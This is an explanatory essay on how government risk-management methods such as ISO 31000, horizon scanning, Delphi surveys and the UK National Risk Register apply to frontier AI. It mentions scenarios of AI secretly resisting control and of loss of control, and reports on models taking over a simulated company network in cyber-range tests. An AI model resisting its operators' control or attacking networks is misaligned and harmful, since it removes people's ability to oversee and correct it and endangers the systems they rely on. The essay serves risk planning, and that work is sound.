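# Government risk management applied to advanced AI: what carries over and what does not

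## How governments manage risk, and what their methods depend on

Risk management is the organised effort to find out what could go wrong, judge how likely and how bad it would be, and decide what to do about it. Governments apply it to floods, epidemics, terrorism, medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations, and over several decades they have built agencies, standards and a technical vocabulary for it. Officials and companies have recently begun to apply these methods to advanced artificial intelligence, sometimes closely and sometimes only in name. Whether the methods work for AI depends on whether the conditions they rely on elsewhere also hold for AI.

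### The cycle

A common statement of the method is ISO 31000, a guideline that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) wrote for organisations of every kind. Its core is a repeating cycle. An organisation sets the scope of the exercise and the criteria for judging risks. It then identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria, treats the ones it will not accept, and reviews the result before starting again.

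This example of a railway level crossing uses invented figures. The railway sets the scope as this one crossing, its approaches by road and rail, and the people who use it. Its criterion is that the chance of a fatal collision should be no higher than one in 10,000 a year. For identification, the railway lists the ways a train could hit someone. A car could stall on the tracks, a driver could steer round a lowered half-barrier, a warning light could fail, or ice could stop a lorry from braking. For analysis, it looks up 500 similar crossings and finds five fatal collisions in ten years, which is five in 5,000 crossing-years, or a chance of one in 1,000 a year. For evaluation, it compares this estimate with the criterion and finds that the risk is ten times the limit.

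Treatment comes next. A bridge would remove the danger but costs too much, so the railway installs full barriers and a detector that stops the train when something blocks the tracks. The barriers prevent four in five collisions, which lowers the yearly chance to one in 5,000. The detector prevents half of the rest, which lowers it to one in 10,000, just inside the limit. Review continues after that. Staff log every broken barrier and near miss, and they recalculate the risk when a new housing estate doubles the traffic.

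Engineering is only one way to treat a risk. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the British government's guide for its own departments, updated in June 2025, lists six options. A department can give up the activity, take more risk to pursue an opportunity, knowingly keep the risk, change its likelihood, change its consequences, or share it, for instance through a contract. Sharing is a weak option where lives are at stake, because insurance shifts the cost of a collision without preventing it.

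### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of possible damage, harm is the damage done, and risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with a sea voyage. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a large liner. They argue that safeguards can make a risk as small as we like, but never zero.

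ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. This definition suits a company planning its budget better than it suits public safety, because the objectives are the organisation's own and may not include avoiding harm to outsiders. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a companion document on safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which is the sense that matters for catastrophes.

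To analyze a risk, Kaplan and Garrick ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They describe each scenario with a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is the scenario, *p* its probability and *x* the damage, and they define the risk as the whole set of triplets. They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates risks that hardly anyone would treat alike. For example, a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death. They instead keep the full range of outcomes by plotting a curve that shows the probability of damage of each size or greater, with further curves to show how unsure the analyst is.

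Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, objected that the list of scenarios is never complete. The study was an early case of probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts break an accident into steps and combine their probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick accept that the list is incomplete but reply that every alternative to a reactor has unlisted dangers too. They add a category for "other" scenarios and use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to estimate its frequency from the fact that none has yet occurred.

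A clean safety record can rule out high accident rates, but it barely distinguishes between low ones. Suppose reactors have run for a combined 1,000 years without an accident that analysts had not listed. If such accidents happened once in 100 years on average, the chance of a record that clean would be about one in 22,000, so analysts can dismiss that rate. But the chance would be 90% at a rate of one in 10,000 years, and 99.9% at one in a million years. Estimates for rare disasters therefore depend mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand.

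Kaplan and Garrick also hold that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probabilities, and that when data are scarce, probability is the only tool available. In practice, however, experts sometimes cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them, a condition called deep uncertainty. It matters most for catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a national or global scale, up to human extinction, because records of past events are scarcest there.

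Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it as systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier memo from an overlapping group, describes it as highly capable AI that could pose severe risks to public safety. Breadth is the better starting point, because defining frontier AI by its danger assumes part of what a risk assessment is meant to find out.

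### Planning, regulation and guidance

Governments use this vocabulary for three distinct purposes, one of which is national planning. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, the government's main tool for assessing medium-term risks to the country, helps ministers compare different kinds of danger and prepare for them, but it places no duties on manufacturers.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission each regulate one kind of technology and can refuse permission to operate it. Ziosi and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that the FAA, rather than aviation companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

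Voluntary guidance, such as ISO 31000 and the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offers a method and leaves the decision to the user. ISO states that nobody can be certified against ISO 31000. A company could follow every step of the standard and still accept a great deal of danger, because the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Developers of frontier AI have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The developers write the limits themselves, so these frameworks are not regulation, though the shared vocabulary can make them look like it. The 2025 memo found that developers often don't say what they mean by risk or why they set a threshold where they did.

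### Six conditions

The level crossing was an easy case because six conditions held there that do not hold everywhere. No standard lists them in this form. They are an aid to analysis, and later sections test them against the evidence.

These methods depend on being able to set bounds on the system and its uses. In a mine, an analyst can list the machines, the people near them and the ways in which a malfunction could injure someone. An analyst can't make such a list for a product that strangers can use for any purpose, so the first step of the cycle has no clear end point.

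Governments can estimate a risk when failures are frequent enough or their mechanism is well enough understood. Kaplan and Garrick's example is the turbine trip, an unplanned shutdown of a power station's turbine. Analysts can estimate how often it will happen by combining knowledge of the design, the record of similar plants and the number of trips at the plant in question. Where failures are rare, engineers can sometimes use physics instead of a failure record, as when they calculate the load that a new bridge will bear.

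These methods depend on the technology changing more slowly than it can be assessed. A nuclear plant changes little from year to year, so a study that takes two years still describes the plant at the end. A trading firm can lose millions in seconds, so a two-year study of its positions would be useless. ISO reviews its standards every five years. It confirmed the 2018 edition of its risk management standard, ISO 31000, in 2023, and began the ballot on a committee draft of the next edition on 7 January 2026.

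These methods assume that safeguards fail independently and that the hazard does not adapt to them. The railway multiplied the effect of its barriers by the effect of its detector, which is valid only if the detector still works when the barriers fail. If the circuits for both are in one control cabinet, a single fault can disable them both, and the true risk is higher than the calculated risk. The second assumption holds for floods but not for burglars, who try the back door after finding the front one locked. Last year's break-ins are therefore a poor guide to next year's.

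Government risk management depends on an authority with access to what it regulates and the power to enforce its rules. The FAA can inspect an aircraft design and withhold approval. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has often struggled to enforce its rules because it deals with sovereign governments.

Government risk management depends on society surviving failures and learning from them. Air travel became safer partly because investigators studied accidents and near misses and the industry changed its practices in response. Each crash was terrible for those on board, but the industry survived and could be reformed. Nobody could improve the control of nuclear weapons this way after a full-scale nuclear war.

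These conditions can be partly met, and different steps of the cycle depend on different ones. When failures are too rare to count, analysis suffers most, while identification can go on much as before. When safeguards share a weakness, treatment may be inadequate even if the list of dangers is good. An unmet condition is therefore a reason to check which steps depend on it, but seldom a reason to drop the whole cycle.

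### Misfit, or simply not tried

A method may be missing from AI for reasons unrelated to these conditions, perhaps because nobody has applied it. Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 paper sorts open problems in managing frontier AI into three kinds: scientists lack agreement, AI does not fit established risk management, or a workable practice exists but people carry it out badly or not at all.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model is a problem of missing science. Current techniques hide the knowledge in most situations, but determined users can bring it back, and researchers have not settled how to make the removal last. A company faces a problem of misfit when it tries to draw the boundary of a system that other firms modify, embed in their own products and reuse in unrelated sectors. Rules for using a new model inside the company before release are a problem of poor implementation.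 Other industries have such rules for dangerous materials and experimental reactors, and nothing prevents an AI developer from writing its own.

Of the 39 problems in the paper, 18 are labelled as misfits, 12 concern implementation, eight concern a lack of scientific agreement and one has no label. Five of those eight fall in the analysis step of the cycle, where someone has to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. None falls in planning, where organisations set scope, objectives and criteria. This suggests that some of the early work need not wait for better science.

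I would not rely too heavily on the counts, though. Ziosi and colleagues call their list illustrative and warn that an area may show few problems only because few people have explored it. A single label can also cover several kinds of problem. They class the difficulty of tying limits to actual harm as misfit, but some of it surely comes from missing data, and some from the lack of a regulator willing to set a numerical limit.

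In *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, Murray argues that much of what other industries know about managing risk remains untried in AI, and that developers are reinventing existing methods. Murray considers some of this harmless, such as renaming risk assessment "red-teaming" or "evaluations". The more serious problem is that developers' safeguards may bear little relation to the level of risk, because engineers start from the technology rather than from a full account of who might do what with it.

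Murray concedes that no other field combines the four traits of AI risk, which are that it moves fast, often involves an adversary, is broad, and harms society at large. Murray therefore proposes borrowing methods for each trait from fields that already deal with it. Financial firms cope with speed by giving each type of risk an owner and having the owners meet as a committee. Cybersecurity analysts assess the attacker and the defences separately. Large enterprises use both internal and external auditors, and environmental assessors weigh several kinds of harm and evidence together. This advice is practical and a developer could adopt it quickly, but it is weakest where the traits combine. A trading firm's committee can react fast because losses are immediate and financial, and the firm usually survives them. The same committee would have much less to react to if the harm were slow or irreversible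 and fell on outsiders.

Murray also advises against looking to slow-changing industries such as nuclear power for techniques. This advice seems to conflict with a whole literature that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works, on subjects ranging from early atomic research to international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The differences between AI and nuclear technology are clear in these works. AI is software, private firms lead its development, it changes quickly, and no event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb.

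Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful in three ways even when the match is not close. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave. It can also supply warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and it failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A plan for AI that locks in one country's lead could meet similar opposition. Finally, an analogy can widen the range of policies that people are prepared to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving up national control of the most powerful technology they had. Hatz's argument is consistent with Murray's, which concerns techniques that a company could copy.

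The review can prove only so much, because Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI. This leaves out critics who reject the comparison without doing either. One example from the review shows how the reasoning behind a method can apply to AI even when the method itself does not. Inspectors control nuclear weapons partly by tracking uranium and plutonium. AI has no such material, but it needs advanced chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Several researchers propose tracking those instead. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and controlling them does little once someone has released a trained model for others to copy.

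## Spotting risks early with horizon scanning and scenarios

An engineer can list the dangers of a level crossing from a record of accidents going back to the nineteenth century. Governments have no such record for a new technology, so they use foresight, a family of structured methods for exploring possible futures. Foresight helps them identify more things that could go wrong, ideally while there is still time to act, but it produces few probabilities.

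*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), gives step-by-step instructions for using foresight tools. GO-Science contrasts foresight with forecasting models, which extend past trends and become unreliable when the system behind those trends changes. *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* (Polchar, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), arranges similar tools into a method for uncertain threats that cross national borders.

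### Inside a foresight exercise

The team first agrees on a question and a time horizon. GO-Science recommends a broad question, because a team that asks about the future of the car may miss changes in how people travel.

Horizon scanning is the search for weak signals. GO-Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) describes these as signs of change that begin as background noise but may turn out to be part of a significant pattern. In the toolkit's version, about ten people from different backgrounds each write one page a week about something they have found and why it might matter, which produces about 60 pages in six weeks. Polchar adds patent records, crowd forecasts and generative AI to the usual reading.

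The signals then need sorting, which GO-Science's own technology scanners do every week, according to the OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025). They shortlist those with the most potential impact and policy relevance and take them to a wider group of analysts, who can put the most important ones into an early warning brief for senior policymakers. Many weak signals come to nothing, so GO-Science is also working on a way to rank them by how likely they are to surprise the government.

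Sorting early signals is harder than collecting them. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by organisations ranging from single government units to international bodies. Governments run many scans, but the OECD found that they have trouble interpreting early signals, and it called for firmer standards.

In a Delphi survey, the organisers ask 12 to 16 outside experts to suggest about ten issues each, merge the duplicates and send the list back. Each expert picks the ten most important issues, and the organisers keep roughly the top 40% by votes. In the last round the experts score the remaining issues for importance, and the organisers average the scores. Answers are anonymous, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor. The Food Standards Agency invited 300 people to a larger Delphi survey about the British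 food system and used the results to focus two years of research.

Averaging experts' scores suits food policy better than catastrophic risk. Suppose three of 14 experts give an issue ten out of ten and the other 11 give it two. The issue averages 3.7 and ranks below one that everybody rates as middling. For this reason, GO-Science warns organisers not to discard low-scoring issues, but the vote in the middle round may already have removed them. A Delphi on catastrophic risk therefore needs a separate list for dangers that a few experts rate as extreme.

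*Futures and foresight*, by the OECD's public-sector innovation team, describes a futures wheel as listing a signal's consequences, then the consequences of those, and so on. To take an invented example, suppose horizon scanning finds that small firms are letting AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) pay their invoices. Thieves start sending the agents false invoices, banks refuse to cover the losses, and insurers then demand that a person approve each payment.

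In cross-impact analysis, a team considers what happens when two signals occur together. Suppose another scanner has noticed that most of these agents run on the same two or three AI models. Each development is manageable alone, but together they mean that one flaw could let thieves empty thousands of accounts in an afternoon. The number of pairs grows quickly, with 20 signals making 190 pairs, so the team has to choose which to examine.

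The team then writes scenarios, which are short accounts of different plausible worlds. The simplest method is to combine two uncertainties, such as whether Britain leads or follows in innovation and whether nations are open or closed, to produce four worlds. Polchar calls the equivalent scenarios "Risk-Worlds" and uses them to explore how dangers might appear and interact in different settings. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre combined several of these tools in one study (JRC, 2024). It turned weak signals into snapshots of the future, surveyed experts using the Delphi method and identified ten clusters of risk.

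Finally, officials stress-test a policy by asking how it would fare in each scenario. Suppose they propose that a person must approve any payment above £1,000 that an AI agent wants to make. The rule works if people check what their agents do, but it does little if they approve whatever the agent suggests. Officials might therefore have banks add fake invoices to the approval queue to test whether people are checking.

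### Nanotechnology, twenty years on

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, went through this kind of scrutiny in the 2000s. Enough time has passed to compare the warnings with what happened. The most famous fear was "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that could consume the living world, which the engineer Eric Drexler had described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Toxicologists raised the more mundane concern that particles too small to see would get into lungs, skin and rivers.

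In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Their 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, dismissed self-copying machines as having no basis in foreseeable technology. The academies were more concerned about loose nanoparticles and about carbon nanotubes, which are thin fibres shaped like asbestos. They wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals even when the same substance was already sold in bulk form. They also wanted industry to keep the particles out of the environment as far as possible, and the government to fund a research centre at £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years.

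Ministers accepted much of the analysis but did not fund the centre. In 2007 their own Council for Science and Technology found that the government had been spending about £600,000 a year on research into health and environmental effects. A voluntary scheme for companies to report the nanomaterials they made drew about a dozen submissions in two years.

American agencies foresaw similar dangers and made a similar mistake. A 2007 white paper from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out the research the agency needed, and in 2008 the agency opened a voluntary reporting scheme. The EPA estimated that companies failed to report about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The National Research Council reviewed the federal safety research plan in 2008 and found that it lacked clear goals and a plan of action. The EPA did not issue a compulsory reporting rule until 2017.

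Nobody has built anything like grey goo. The fear that nanoparticles in sunscreen would pass through healthy skin has also mostly proved wrong. In 2013 the European Commission's scientific advisers judged titanium dioxide nanoparticles safe in sunscreen, though not in sprays that people might inhale. The comparison with asbestos was partly right. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues found that long nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation like that caused by asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. The World Health Organization's cancer agency later classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the rest. Asbestos cancers take decades to appear, so it is too early to be sure about people who worked with nanotubes in the 2000s.

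The academies identified the right hazards, and the later failures were in funding and enforcement. The delay probably did less harm than it might have because a nanotube made in 2004 posed the same hazard ten years later, when toxicologists caught up. The academies rejected grey goo after asking whether anyone could build the machines, so the case is poor evidence that dramatic fears are always wrong. Each fear about AI needs the same kind of examination.

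### Five British scenarios for AI

GO-Science first wrote scenarios for AI in 2023, with more than 70 experts, and published them in April 2025. The team chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible worlds. It threw out the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

By June 2026 the field had changed so much that GO-Science rewrote the whole set of scenarios as *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The new version separates job losses from adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and scores each from 1 to 5. A high security score means AI does what its operators intend and misuse is limited. A high access score means many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

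| World in 2030 | What happens | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but freely downloadable models nearly match the best and attackers outpace defenders | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, people stay involved and allies agree safety standards | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
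| Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work, and firms replace staff on a large scale | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and secretly resists control | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, and it leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against each one. It also warns that the real future will mix elements from several of them.

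The warning matters because the set has gaps. The only scenario with AI at the top of the capability scale is also the one where control fails, and both scenarios in the middle of the scale are fairly secure. A department that used only these five would miss AI that can do most office work but often slips out of control. It would also miss AI that surpasses experts and stays obedient, which would still raise the question of whom it obeys. Six uncertainties with five scores each allow 15,625 combinations, so any set of five leaves out most of them. Users should write their own scenarios for the missing combinations that affect their decisions.

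GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the first set to stress-test policies. It is harder to establish whether this changed any of the policies. According to the toolkit, the benefit is often that a bad idea was avoided, and it is hard to prove afterwards that the exercise was the reason. A department could make the link easier to show by writing down its preferred policy before the workshop and comparing it with the one it adopts.

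### Whether foresight can keep up

Assessors may not have years to study the risks of AI, as they did with nanotechnology. The evidence on this comes from tests of what models can do and from forecasts by people who study them.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks that leading models can complete in about half of attempts. In the figures GO-Science cites, that length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. GO-Science recommends three to six months for a Delphi survey, so the length could double once or twice during a single survey. The measure covers only software work, and GO-Science cautions that it doesn't show that models can work as independently in messier jobs.

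Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, follow a similar pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that by December two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the result doesn't prove that they could break into a well-guarded company. But it is still good evidence of how fast models are improving. The change took about eight months, and a government that reviews its risks once a year could have missed it.

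Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

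These people were not all predicting the same thing, and forecasts depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for RAND, an American research organisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116. Rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

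Better definitions would not settle when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The timing of AGI is therefore deeply uncertain. Forecasters also lack a track record, because hardly any of their AGI forecasts have come due. But the review finds that most methods have moved towards earlier dates. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, and some laboratory leaders expect AGI within one to four years.

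Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, and should stop trying to settle on a date. Military planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. Capability-based planning, which starts from what an opponent could do, rests on the same idea. The advice is sound, and it still applies if the predicted date is wrong. However, three commercial language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which people then checked and revised. This is in tension with the review's recommendation that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

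### Why warnings go nowhere

Someone has to be responsible for acting on a warning. In *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks*, the OECD compared Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States and found that all four had trouble acting on risks they had identified. Ireland assigns each risk to a lead department but has no standard procedure for new risks that cross departments. An American official told the OECD that leaders hesitate to take on a risk when no money comes with it. Governments are especially likely to have this trouble with AI, because it affects defence, policing, health and employment at once.

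Britain set up a Central AI Risk Function in 2023 to keep a register of AI risks. That gives one team the job of monitoring them, but the departments with the power to act have other priorities. Israel's approach is worth copying because it requires ministries to plan for risks outside their explicit mandates.

Foresight teams can also be shut down. *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a set of case studies by the School of International Futures, records that Health Canada opened a foresight unit in 2006 and closed it in 2009. Malaysia launched a national programme for 2050 in 2017, and a new government dissolved it the next year. Policy Horizons Canada, a central unit, has outlasted several governments. The School of International Futures credits this partly to a steering committee of deputy ministers and to close ties with the Privy Council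 Office, which connect its work to ordinary policymaking.

Even when someone is responsible for a warning, it may not lead to action if nobody has specified what would trigger a response. The American voluntary reporting scheme for nanotechnology set no threshold at which poor participation would make reporting compulsory, and the rule requiring it came nine years after the scheme. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking long timelines once systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or once they largely automate more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test the first ability, but only the laboratories can measure the share of research they have automated, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to hesitate to share it for competitive reasons. A government that wants to use the second trigger would have to secure access to the data beforehand.

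### What ministers should receive

A good exercise on AI would give ministers a short document that they could act on without reading the 60 pages of scans. It would list the dangers with the evidence for each, including those that only a few experts consider serious. It would show how current policy would perform in several scenarios, including at least one in which AI surpasses human experts within two years. Where forecasters disagree, it would give the range of dates and the reasons for it rather than an average, because averaging 2030 and 2050 gives a date that neither group expects.

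Each serious danger would also need an entry that names an indicator, a threshold, an owner and an action. For attacks on hospitals and power grids, the indicator might be the AI Security Institute's network tests, and the threshold a publicly available model beating an actively defended network in half its runs. The owner, the national cyber agency, would then have 30 days to make hospitals and grid operators install overdue security updates, with money the treasury had already set aside.

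The document should have an expiry date, perhaps six months away, and some results should trigger an earlier review. GO-Science defines the bottom of its capability scale as AI substantially better than what existed in mid-2026, so even its slowest scenario needs checking as models improve.

Ministers should then rehearse the plan. The OECD found that exercises for emerging risks are not widespread. They are an inexpensive way to find flaws in the plan, such as a named official who lacks the legal power to give the order, or test results that would arrive a month after the decision is due.

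## Ranking AI against other national risks

Foresight produces a list of dangers, and a government with a limited budget has to decide which to prepare for first. Britain does this with a national risk register, a published ranking of the most serious risks to the country by likelihood and impact. The method works well for floods and power cuts, but it is difficult to apply to AI because each risk needs a probability before it can be ranked, and foresight supplies few probabilities.

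### From scenario to matrix

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. A government department is responsible for each risk and writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines this as the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. The current scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

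The department then estimates the chance that an event this bad will happen at least once in the assessment period. For accidents and natural hazards, it uses data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, it weighs the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then turns the result into a percentage.

Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The department scores each from 0 to 5 and combines the scores into one. The UK government's 2025 register gives these bands for likelihood and for two of the measures of impact:

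| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Experts from universities, industry and charities challenge each risk's likelihood and impact scores. The scores then determine where the risk's dot sits on a five-by-five matrix. In the risk's individual entry, lines extending from the dot show how uncertain the scores are.

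The register's bands for deaths rise about fivefold at each step, so a rail crash and a pandemic can appear on the same chart, but the scale stops at 5. Hilton told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that COVID-19 would score 7 or 8 if the scale continued. On the same pattern, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11. A disaster that kills 1,001 people gets the same top score for deaths as one that kills 69 million, so the score cannot distinguish the worst AI scenarios from much smaller disasters.

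Hilton, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also questions how departments choose their scenarios. The worst case for influenza reflected what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". If departments choose scenarios this way, a risk's ranking depends partly on how much the government feels able to handle.

### How far ahead and how unlikely

Hilton reported that the assessment looked only two years ahead and left out anything less likely than a one-in-100,000-year event. The Cabinet Office has since extended the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards, but kept it at two years for attacks because those threats change faster. An earlier version looked 20 years ahead, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, so ministers can change the horizon.

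The published documents do not confirm the likelihood floor, and describe the lowest band only as under 0.2%. Hilton drew on interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants and may well be right about the classified version. Such a floor would exclude a kilometre-wide asteroid strike, which happens roughly once in 500,000 years, regardless of how many people it would kill.

A likelihood floor creates a different problem for AI, because officials need a fairly accurate estimate of likelihood to apply it, and they don't have one for an unfamiliar technology. Hilton objects that they may then exclude a risk based on a guess.

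### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

For more than a decade before 2020, the government ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks facing Britain, but its scenario was influenza. In the register, it estimated that other emerging infectious diseases could kill up to 100 people, and the health department based its plans on influenza. Hilton found that those plans mentioned possible school closures and isolating the sick but did not discuss lockdowns. COVID-19, which is caused by a coronavirus, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

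Civil servants told Hilton that choosing influenza was justifiable on the evidence available in 2017, and the government points out that any virus spread by breathing has much in common with influenza. However, academic papers from the same period warned that other kinds of pandemic could kill millions.

In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021), a House of Lords committee reviewed the whole system and found that a method many countries admired had left Britain unprepared for a danger at the top of its own list. The committee blamed a culture of secrecy that kept outside experts from challenging the assessment, and it called for less effort on forecasting separate risks and more on general resilience. CSER, Hilton's research centre, highlights the committee's finding of a "bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". In a later debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing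 for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one member described joining the committee in the hope of working on dangers such as AI, but finding that officials rarely thought more than two years ahead.

The official COVID-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The inquiry criticised the reliance on a single scenario and the focus on coping with a disease's effects instead of preventing its spread. It recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios.

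In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government now plans for "disease X", an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill, and puts its likelihood at 5–25% over five years. The method is still based on reasonable worst-case scenarios, but departments can now write several for one risk.

AI needs several scenarios too. If the only one were a criminal using a chatbot to plan a cyber attack, departments would improve their cyber defences and do nothing about a system that its own operator cannot switch off. This would be true even if AI were at the top of the risk matrix.

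The register also tends to add risks after they have happened. Officials added volcanic ash in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although there was good evidence of the danger from the 1700s. They added disinformation in 2020, after it had led people to attack 5G equipment. Loss of control is a risk in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and control is costly or impossible to regain. If officials wait for an incident before listing it, they might not list it until a catastrophe has happened.

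### AI as a chronic risk

The government classifies risks as acute or chronic. An acute risk is a discrete event that may need an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk gradually damages the economy, security or way of life, as antimicrobial resistance does. The 2026 guide treats AI as a chronic risk.

What officials have to write about a risk depends on whether it is classed as acute or chronic. For an acute risk, they write a scenario, score its likelihood and impact, and list what responders would need. For a chronic risk, they write a narrative in a separate document, the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in 2025. It covers 26 risks and gives none of them a probability, on the grounds that such scoring works less well for problems that are long-lasting and spread across many systems. The team instead held workshops on possible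 futures and mapped how the risks affect one another.

The entry on AI covers biased decisions, job losses, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks, an arms race between countries and the possible use of AI to design biological weapons. It does not mention loss of control, even though it focuses on frontier AI. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. The computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, according to the same document, so the entry will be out of date for most of the time until it is replaced.

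In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered a written question on whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He did not commit to including them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He cited AI's status as a chronic risk, the Chronic Risks Analysis, and a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Only the DSIT register covers loss of control, and it is not the register that local emergency planners use.

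The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July, listing 95 risks, counting linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven additions, including cyber attacks on water, data infrastructure and police systems, and linked them to rapid advances in AI. None of the additions it names is loss of control over AI. In the register, AI mainly makes other risks worse, for example by automating cyber attacks and letting less skilled people carry them out.

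Departments must now show how chronic risks such as AI affect each acute risk they own. This rule works well for AI-assisted crime, because the register already has entries for cyber attacks. It does little for an accident with no human attacker, because the register may have no entry to amend.

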